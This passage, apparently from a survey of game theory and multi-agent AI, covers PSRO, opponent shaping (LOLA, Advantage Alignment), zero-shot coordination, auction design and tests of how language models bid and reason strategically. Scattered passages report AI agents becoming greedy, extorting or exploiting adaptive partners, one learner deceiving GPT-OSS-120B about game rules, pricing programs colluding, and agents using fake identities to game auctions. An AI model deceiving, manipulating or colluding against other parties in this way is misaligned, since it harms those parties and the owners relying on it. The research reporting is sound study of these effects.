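The opponents don't change during step 3, so the environment is stationary again and ordinary reinforcement learning works. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both pools start with rock alone. The best response is paper, so both players add it. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors, so both players add scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy improves on it. A player who always responded to the latest strategy would go from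 scissors back to rock and keep cycling.

This procedure reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player games if the best responses are exact, though it may have to add every strategy first. Trained networks only approximate best responses. In a small poker game, Lanctot and colleagues' method won more from weak opponents than a neural version of fictitious play, which responds to the average of past strategies, but it ended further from equilibrium. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) is a recent variant in which language models write the strategies as readable code.

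A third response is centralised training, in which agents that act separately learn with the help of a critic that sees all of them. Ryan Lowe and colleagues proposed a version for mixed-motive games in 2017. It gives each agent its own critic, since the agents have different rewards:

1. Each agent chooses actions from its own observations alone.
2. During training, each agent's critic sees every agent's observations and actions, and learns to predict the rewards that its own agent will get.
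3. Each agent shifts towards the actions that its critic rates highly.
4. After training, the agents act without the critics.

In the stag hunt, the value of hunting stag drifts for an independent learner as its partner changes. A central critic is given both agents' actions, so it learns that hunting stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if not, and these values don't drift. In longer games the problem partly returns, because a critic's predictions depend on how the agents will act later. The method also requires someone to have access to all the agents during training, which competing firms are unlikely to allow.

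### Why independent learners defect

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a learner that treats its partner's moves as fixed always shifts towards defection. Repeating the game helps only if the partner already rewards cooperation. Two untrained agents respond to each other more or less at random, so neither is penalised for defecting. Both learn to defect, and after that neither meets a partner that would reward cooperation. But pricing programs that learn independently have sometimes settled on collusive prices.

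Language models start out more cooperative because they have learned from human text and been trained to behave well. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models stay cooperative with further training. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three social dilemmas, rewarding each agent for its own payoff, and all of the models became greedy.

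In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players split ten coins each round. Each player privately gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other at 1. They exchange one message each and then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, the coins are shared in proportion to the claims. If the player with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, the players average 50 points each per round. If both always claim all ten, they get five coins each and average (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 points. The trained agents told each other their hands honestly and then each claimed all ten coins.

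### Shaping what the other agent learns

An agent that knows its partner is learning can try to influence what it learns. This is opponent shaping, and Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, was the first to do it by differentiating through the other agent's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine the two agents' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step it expects the other to take next. The symbol ∇₂ means the slope with respect to θ₂. The resulting update is:

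θ₁ becomes θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here δ is agent 1's own step size, and the term δ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary learning update. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the other agent's strategy would affect agent 1's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can change the direction in which the other agent learns.

In the xy game, V₁ = xy and V₂ = −xy. If δ and η are equal, the extra term is −η²x for the first player and −η²y for the second. These terms pull x and y towards zero. The distance from equilibrium changes by a factor of √(1 − η² + η⁴) at each step, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 steps is about 0.7% of its starting value, compared with 145 times its starting value without the extra terms.

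In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium of matching pennies in 98.8% of cases. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round and LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

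LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. As *COLA* (2022) points out, this assumption is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes the result as arrogance, because each agent pushes ahead expecting the other to give way. LOLA also needs the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them, and the computation it requires grows with the square of their number. That makes it impractical for language models, which have billions of parameters.

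### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoided these calculations by letting the shaper learn from experience how its opponent changes. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose an action by producing one token. They played five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its strategy after every episode, but the shaper updated only after all five, to maximise its total payoff. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn which early behaviour made the opponent more profitable later. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

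| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Ordinary learners settled on one equilibrium or the other, and the shaper always got the one it preferred. In the stag hunt, 90% of the ordinary pairs ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. So the same technique can exploit a partner or solve a coordination problem, depending on the game.

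The prisoner's dilemma result is the most striking. Mutual defection gave each player 1, so the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 a round by always defecting, yet it kept cooperating and earned only 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, then slowly stopped. Since the opponent was not playing a best response, the score may depend on how slowly the opponent learned and when training ended. An ordinary learner given a count of past outcomes within each episode gained no such advantage. But the researchers tuned the shaper's training separately for each game and tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation.

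Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a different kind of shaping, to make language models cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action at time t in proportion to its advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment adds a term proportional to agent 2's advantage, A₂(t), multiplied by the sum of agent 1's earlier advantages, weighted towards recent ones. This term reinforces actions that help agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing well and actions that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing badly, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate. The method needs no second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents.

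These are the payoffs in Trust-and-Split. "Selfish" agents trained on their own payoff and "team" agents on the sum of both.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Team | Team | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
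| Advantage Alignment | Team | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Team agents do best with each other and worst against a selfish partner. Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the gains from cooperation for protection against selfish partners, though they also exploit team agents somewhat. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner learned to cooperate. A similar learner had instead exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, partly by telling it that scissors beat rock. The training isn't reliable yet. Two of eight Qwen runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. The method also needs both agents' rewards during training.

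### Cooperation from guessing who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to cooperate without any special shaping term. The agents were sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, and they played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves.

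The agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers told them at the start who the opponent was, or removed the fixed strategies, they learned to defect. Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages:

1. An agent that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and switch to a best response within a single game.
2. A new agent, training against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. It played so that the first agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms.
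3. Two extorting agents, playing each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced this.

So an agent can pressure an opponent that adapts quickly, and when both agents do this, they end up cooperating. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has no adaptation to influence. The mix of opponents seems to matter too. Piche and colleagues found that training against saved copies of the same agent, without the Advantage Alignment term, still led to greed, perhaps because the copies were too alike. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach will scale to large language models, which already adapt to what they read, but their evidence comes from small networks in one game.

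### Cooperation with strangers

Agents that share a goal can also fail with a partner they haven't trained with. Lanctot and colleagues took independent learners from separate training runs with the same setup and paired them in a game of laser tag. The new pairs' joint score was 34% lower than the original pairs' on the smallest map and 72% lower on the largest. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these drops to between 5% and 15%.

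The effect is more extreme in Hanabi. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from other runs. The agents had invented private conventions. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". The rules favour neither meaning, and self-play rewards any convention that both copies of an agent share, so each run happens to find a different one.

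In zero-shot coordination, several designers may agree on a learning method in advance, but not on a strategy. Each then trains an agent separately, and the agents must cooperate well the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine levers is worth 1 point, and a match on the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but strangers have no way to agree on which, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They should both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

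Other-play leads agents to this answer with a slight change to self-play. In each training game, the program randomly relabels for one partner whatever is interchangeable, such as the nine equal levers or the five colours in Hanabi. A code that depends on a particular label stops working, so the agent learns a strategy that works under any relabelling. In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score with strangers from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a side task, in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable, raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best of these agents and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent.

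Other-play requires specifying in advance what is interchangeable, which Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, stress is hard to compute. They instead trained a hierarchy of agents, each responding to the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has agents learn a broader set of equivalences than simple relabelling. Another approach is to train with many different partners, though Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that variety alone often isn't enough. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had agents coordinate by attending to the same conspicuous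 objects, much as strangers might choose the lever that stands out.

Bandyopadhyay (2025) proved in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence* that an agent joining a group without information about its members may be unable to choose a strategy that works with all of them, even if they are rational and able to cooperate with one another. The newcomer can learn such a strategy by watching enough of their interactions.

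Language models now do better than these specialised methods on some of the standard tests. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers, meaning partners it had not trained with, and to test and revise it by self-play. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, partners must settle on a convention as they play. Self-play networks scored 145 there with their training partners and −81 with strangers, while other-play networks scored 121 and −3. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 with strangers. The programs also worked with those written by other companies' models.

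In Hanabi, the programs scored at most about 21 when paired with unfamiliar programs from the same model, compared with over 24 for the best trained networks. But when given a written description of conventions that human players use, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 20.25 with a bot that follows those conventions. None of the trained networks, which had no such description, reached 6 with the bot. A network that trained by self-play while partly imitating such a program scored about 24 with networks of the same kind and 22 with the bot.

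It is less clear that these programs are strangers in the original sense. In the lever problem, the players share only the rules, whereas language models have read much of the same text and may find the same conventions natural. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people also rely on a shared background when they cooperate with strangers. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the scores, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the Overcooked V2 layouts, yet its programs beat every earlier method in the comparison. The researchers did not test the programs with human partners.

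## How can rules be designed so that self-interested agents produce good outcomes?

So far the agents have taken the rules of their game as given and looked for a good strategy. In mechanism design, the designer starts from a desired outcome, such as selling an item to whoever values it most, and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. This is difficult because the right outcome usually depends on things only the players know, such as how much the item is worth to each bidder. If the seller simply asks them, bidders have a reason to lie.

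### Why honesty pays in a second-price auction

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben. If the winner pays their own bid, Ann gains nothing by bidding 10. She wants to bid just above Ben, so she has to guess his bid. If she guesses too low, Ben gets the painting even though he values it less. In 1961 William Vickrey analysed a different rule, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their true values, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The table shows what she would gain from three possible bids.

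| | Ben bids 5 | Ben bids 7 | Ben bids 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann bids 6** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann bids 10** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Ann bids 12** | 5 | 3 | −1 |

Bidding 10 is never worse than any other bid:

- If Ben bids less than 10, Ann wins by bidding 10 and pays Ben's bid. Any other winning bid costs her the same, and a losing bid gives up the gain.
- If Ben bids more than 10, Ann loses by bidding 10 and gets nothing. She could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to her.
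- If Ben bids exactly 10, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

The same holds for Ben. When Ann bids 10, he can win only by paying 10 for something worth 7 to him. A player's bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. A mechanism with this property is called strategy-proof. No player can gain by lying alone, but players may still gain by colluding. For example, if Ben agrees to bid nothing, Ann gets the painting for free.

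### The general rule

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, everyone reports how much they value each possible outcome, and the mechanism selects the outcome x with the highest total. Each player then pays for the harm they cause the others:

payment of player i = (the best total the others could get without i) − (the total the others get at x).

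In the painting auction, Ben would get 7 without Ann and gets 0 with her, so she pays 7. Player i's payoff is i's own value for the outcome x, plus the others' reported values for x, minus a term that i's report can't affect. An honest report therefore makes the mechanism choose the x that maximises i's payoff.

Suppose two advertising slots are for sale. Ann values the pair at 10 and has no use for one alone, Ben values the first slot at 7, and Cara values the second at 6. Ben and Cara win because their combined value of 13 is more than Ann's 10. Ben pays 10 − 6 = 4 and Cara pays 10 − 7 = 3, so the seller gets 7 even though Ann offered 10. If Ben and Cara had both claimed a value of 10, each would have paid 10 − 10 = 0. A single bidder using two names could also win both slots for nothing this way, which is a concern with software agents because they can easily create new identities.

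The revelation principle lets designers concentrate on mechanisms that reward honesty. It states that if some mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, then another mechanism produces the same outcome by asking players for their private information, with honesty as an equilibrium. The proof constructs the second mechanism by adding a proxy to the first that plays each player's equilibrium strategy for them. For example, when two bidders have values spread evenly from zero upwards and the winner pays their own bid, each bids half their value in equilibrium, so the proxy asks for the value and bids half of it. If a player could gain by lying to the proxy, they could also have gained by changing their bid in the original auction, so the original bids would not have been an equilibrium.

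### What no set of rules can do

VCG relies on payments, which elections and school admissions don't allow. Suppose four voters rank X over Y over Z, three rank Y over X over Z, and two rank Z over Y over X. If each votes for their favourite, X wins. If the last two vote for Y instead, Y wins, which they prefer. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences under almost any voting rule. If at least three outcomes can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule involves no chance, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one voter decide. Voting for the worse of two options never helps, but when there are three, voting for a favourite that can't win means giving up a say between the other two. Gibbard's proof shows that a strategy-proof rule would yield a collective ranking that meets the conditions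 of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which only a dictatorship can satisfy.

Payments have limits too. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for a car, and either value may be higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can make honesty an equilibrium, complete every trade that would benefit both, leave neither side worse off than walking away, and avoid a subsidy. VCG meets the first three conditions but needs a subsidy. If the car is worth 10 to the buyer and 7 to the seller, the buyer pays 7 and the seller receives 10, so somebody else has to provide 3. VCG rewards each side's honesty with the whole gain from the trade, so the two rewards add up to twice that gain. Other mechanisms that meet the first three conditions can reduce these rewards, but not by enough to avoid a subsidy on average.

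If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best unsubsidised mechanism allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains. Two agents haggling over a car will therefore miss some deals that would have benefited both buyer and seller, however clever the agents are.

Computation is another limit. With 30 items for sale there are over a billion possible bundles, so bidders can't list a value for each. Even with short lists of bids, choosing the best compatible set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Using a fast approximation with VCG payments can make lying profitable, because a false report may lead the program to a better allocation that it would otherwise have missed. Around 2000 Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen founded algorithmic mechanism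 design, which looks for fast, strategy-proof rules that come close to the best outcome. For example, if each bidder wants one particular bundle, a program can accept bids greedily and charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won.

### Letting a neural network write the rules

Sellers often want revenue, which VCG doesn't maximise. Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981, but nobody has a general formula even for two items and two bidders. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in 2002 that a computer should design the mechanism for each case. Their method, automated mechanism design, used linear programming, with separate variables for every combination of values the bidders might have. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) explains why this doesn't scale. With k possible values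 per item, n bidders and m items, there are k^(nm) combinations, which is 10^30 for ten values, three bidders and ten items.

Paul Dütting and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). Their system, RegretNet, learns as follows:

1. The program draws random sets of bidder values.
2. An allocation network turns the bids into probabilities that each bidder gets each item. It includes a dummy bidder so that items can go unsold.
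3. A payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of what they expect to receive. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than the items are worth.
4. For each bidder, the program searches for the most profitable lie, with the other bids fixed. The gain from that lie is the bidder's regret.
5. Training adjusts both networks to raise revenue and reduce regret.

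As *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) sets out, training minimises this quantity, added up over the bidders:

−(expected payment) + λ × regret + (ρ/2) × regret².

The weights λ and ρ set how heavily regret counts against revenue. The penalty is a compromise because a network can't train directly on strategy-proofness, which requires honesty to be at least as good as every possible lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies the need to cover every lie as the main technical obstacle.

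RegretNet came close to the best possible revenue for a strategy-proof auction wherever that optimum was known, and sometimes slightly exceeded it. Jiang and his coauthors show how this can happen in an auction with two bidders and two items, where each item is worth 3 to a bidder with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise. No strategy-proof auction can earn more than 7.4774 on average, but RegretNet earned 7.5017. Its bidders could still gain about 0.005 by lying, and the revenue figure assumes they bid truthfully.

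The remaining gain from lying, known as regret, may also be larger than reported, since a weak search misses the best lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested published systems using one another's search settings. In an auction with three bidders and ten items, the measured regret of a system called RegretFormer rose 28-fold, from about 0.005 to 0.144. A thorough search is slow. For another system, with five bidders and ten items, it took 217 hours and found about 35 times as much regret as a three-hour search. The paper proposes looking for the best lie about each item separately and starting the full search from there, which reduces the time to a few hours.

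*GemNet* (2024) avoids the problem by making honesty exactly optimal. For each bidder, a network uses the other bidders' reports to produce a menu of bundles and prices, and the bidder gets whichever option is best according to their own report. Their report can't change the menu, so lying can't get them a better option. In the simplest case, a second-price auction, Ann's menu is the painting at Ben's bid or nothing. The hard part is stopping two bidders from choosing the same item, which GemNet does by adjusting the menus after training.

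Jiang and colleagues trained another network to find proven upper limits on revenue. When values are spread evenly, the limits are within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two items. The learned auctions are therefore close to the best possible, at least in these small cases. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) takes another approach, keeping only RegretNet's allocation network and verifying after training that the resulting auctions are fully strategy-proof.

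### When the bidders are language models

Honesty is a best strategy in a strategy-proof auction, but bidders may not see this. In second-price auctions, for example, people often bid above their value. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older language models, chosen because they could follow the rules but still made mistakes. Three bidders had private values between $0 and $49. The table shows the average difference between bid and value in a sealed-bid auction and in an ascending "clock" auction, where the price rises and bidders decide at each step whether to stay.

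| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four underbid on average. Their sealed-bid plans most often said to bid a little below value to keep a profit, which makes sense in a different auction, where the winner pays their own bid. GPT-4o applied the same habit under three payment rules, bidding 82% of its value when the winner paid their own bid and 88% when the winner paid the second- or third-highest bid. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bids under these rules are two-thirds of value, full value and twice the value, respectively.

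The clock auction has the same dominant strategy as the sealed auction but makes it easier to see. Suppose the price is 6 and Ann's value is 10. The worst she can do by planning to stay until 10 is gain nothing, which is also the best she can do by leaving now. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof. In the sealed auction, a bid of 10 might gain nothing and a bid of 8 might gain a lot, depending on Ben's bid. To see that 10 is better, Ann has to compare the two bids against each bid Ben might make.

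Better explanations also helped. In sealed-bid auctions, telling the models that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. None of the 600 plans they wrote after reading this explanation repeated it, so a model's stated reasoning is a poor guide to whether an explanation worked. Asking the models to think about the other bidders raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71, although neither consideration affects the best bid. These effects are tentative because they weren't statistically significant in a stricter test that treated each of the four models as one observation.

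Newer models do better but can still be sensitive to wording. Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value under the standard description, but when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, its bids were off by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans for that version, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which was the wrong game. GPT-5 had almost no error under either description.

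Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with people in published experiments. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid in this study, so the direction of its small errors seems to depend on the setup. The three large models without extended reasoning had more trouble with first-price auctions than with second-price ones, as people do. Shah and colleagues suggest using such models to screen auction designs meant for people, but not to predict how large people's errors will be. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length, bid too accurately to be useful for such screening.

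Outcomes can be good even when bids aren't honest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, yet with both models the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. The result is efficient as long as that bidder bids highest, but the seller's revenue depends on the size of the bids.

Results are similar in matching markets, which assign people to places without payments. In deferred acceptance, students apply to schools in order of preference, each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, and rejected students apply to their next choice. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the students. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because they care only about their own place. Zhu's team found that the four older models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling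 the models that a rejection only redirects an application cut this to 0.2%. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that language-model agents came closer to the designer's intended result under strategy-proof rules.

A mechanism can't correct an agent that has the wrong preferences. Guo (2026) points out in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the same model may rank outcomes differently under different prompts. VCG still rewards an honest report of whatever values the prompt produces, but those may not be the owner's values. Suppose a badly worded instruction leads Ann's agent to treat the painting as worth 6. It honestly bids 6 and loses to Ben's 7, so Ann misses a gain of 3. Nothing in the auction reveals the mistake. The agent is misaligned with its principal, and Ann has to fix that before the auction starts.

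### Designing an agent is also a game

Owners also consider other people's agents when choosing their own. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat this choice as a game and argue that it needs a mediator, an entity that helps the players reach a better outcome. In their example, two firms use agents to bargain over a contract. Each firm chooses an expensive model or a cheap one, and Firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Stronger models increase the total gain, while the tool also shifts bargaining power towards Firm 2. Firm 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

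| | Firm 1: expensive | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 2: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Firm 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Firm 2: expensive + tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Firm 2: cheap + tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 does better with the cheap model, and Firm 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other firm does. Each firm then gets 3.90. If both used expensive models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, so the equilibrium is worse for both, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the payoff formulas, so the example shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

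Of the four kinds of mediator described, one restricts the agents' options. If a platform bans the tool, both firms choose cheap models, and Firm 1 gets 4.62 while Firm 2 gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but Firm 2 loses 0.05, so it has a reason to resist the ban.

Another kind of mediator offers payments. Suppose two firms must each choose a format for their agents' messages. If both use ordinary language, Firm 1 gets 5 and Firm 2 gets 3. If both use a structured format, Firm 1 gets 3 and Firm 2 gets 5. If the formats differ, each gets −2. The mediator promises Firm 1 a bonus of 6 if it uses ordinary language and Firm 2 doesn't. Firm 1 would then get 4 in that case, more than the 3 from matching Firm 2's structured format, so ordinary language becomes its dominant choice. Firm 2 then chooses ordinary language too, because it gets 3 instead of −2, and the mediator never has to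 pay.

A mediator can also recommend actions, as a traffic light does. If the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose which format to recommend, each firm's average payoff is 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. The last kind controls what information each firm receives.

There may be no one with the authority to mediate. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central body that could impose payments. But the four kinds of mediation require different powers. A ban requires control over the tools, a bonus requires credible funds, and a coin toss requires only that both firms can see it and trust it.

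Using a mediator can also be voluntary. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a definition by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz in which a mediator acts only for players who choose to delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, both players get 3 if they delegate. If only one delegates, the other gets at most 1. The mediator doesn't need power over players who stay out, because delegating is never worse than acting alone.

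The same approach would work for the two firms. If both delegate, the mediator could toss a coin to decide whether both use expensive models or both use cheap ones, in either case without the tool. The firms would average 4.27 and 4.04. If only one delegates, the mediator would choose that firm's dominant option, which leaves the other with at most 3.90. Both firms therefore have a reason to delegate. But delegation has to be binding, because Firm 2 would want to add the tool however the coin lands. Someone also has to check which agents the firms deploy.

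*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) notes that mediators that punish players for not delegating produce poor results away from equilibrium, such as when some players stay out anyway. It proposes a mediator that tries to help those who delegate without making any of them worse off. Players may also choose the mediator themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), a test of cooperation among language-model agents, each player proposes a mediator, the players vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.

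An AI mediator in a human dispute may have no power beyond making suggestions. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared such a system with human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. The AI suggested trade-offs much more often and was better at finding joint gains when there was a lot to gain.

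## How well do language models reason about other players?

A language model that bids in an auction or negotiates the price of a car has to predict what the other players will do. Researchers test this ability mostly with small games, and a model's score depends heavily on how they define good play.

### Measuring strategic skill

In a guessing game that economists call the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If people guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is two thirds of 33, or 22, and one more step gives 15. With further steps, the guesses shrink towards 0, the only equilibrium. A player's guess therefore roughly measures their depth of reasoning, the number of steps they took.

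The equilibrium answer, 0, loses against people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that the typical first guess is around 37, which makes the target, two thirds of that, about 25. A player who guesses 22 misses by 3, while a player who guesses 0 misses by 25, about as much as someone who guesses 50. A guess of 0 is therefore perfect if researchers score players by their distance from equilibrium, but one of the worse answers if they score them by results against people.

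Exploitability is how much a player would lose to an opponent who knew their strategy and responded perfectly. In the penalty kicks described earlier, a kicker who shoots left three times in eight scores 65% of the time whatever the keeper does. One who shoots left half the time scores 60% against a keeper who always dives left, so this kicker's exploitability is 5 percentage points. The same kicker scores 70% against a keeper who always dives right. An exploitable player can therefore do better than an unexploitable one against weak opponents.

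Outside zero-sum games, researchers can calculate how much a player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls this the deviation gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the deviation gain is 0 for each of two defectors and 2 for each of two cooperators, even though the cooperators earn three times as much as the defectors. A model that defects may have understood the game perfectly, so a cooperation rate measures a model's disposition more than its skill.

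The easiest measure to collect is a model's average payoff against a fixed pool of opponents. Public leaderboards such as Google's Kaggle Game Arena, which added poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf to chess in early 2026, rank models by their results against one another. These rankings can change if the pool of opponents changes.

### The models of 2023 and 2024

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Elif Akata and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), reported one of the first broad tests, which covered the 144 distinct two-player games mentioned earlier. GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which reward self-interest, but after a partner defected once, it never cooperated with that partner again. It did badly in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. When its partner alternated between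 the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It could predict the partner's next move if asked, and it began to alternate too when the researchers asked for that prediction before each choice.

Other studies found similar limits. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which models struggled with recursive reasoning, or working out what others think that others think. GPT-4 did worse than human players on GameBench, a set of nine games. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari found that GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story around a game than on its payoffs.

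Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify the strategies behind such choices. They generated artificial prisoner's dilemma games between players that always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or play "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They trained a neural network on these games to recognise the four strategies, which it did with about 94% accuracy even when 5% of the moves were random errors. They then applied it to games between language models and kept only the cases where it was at least 90% confident.

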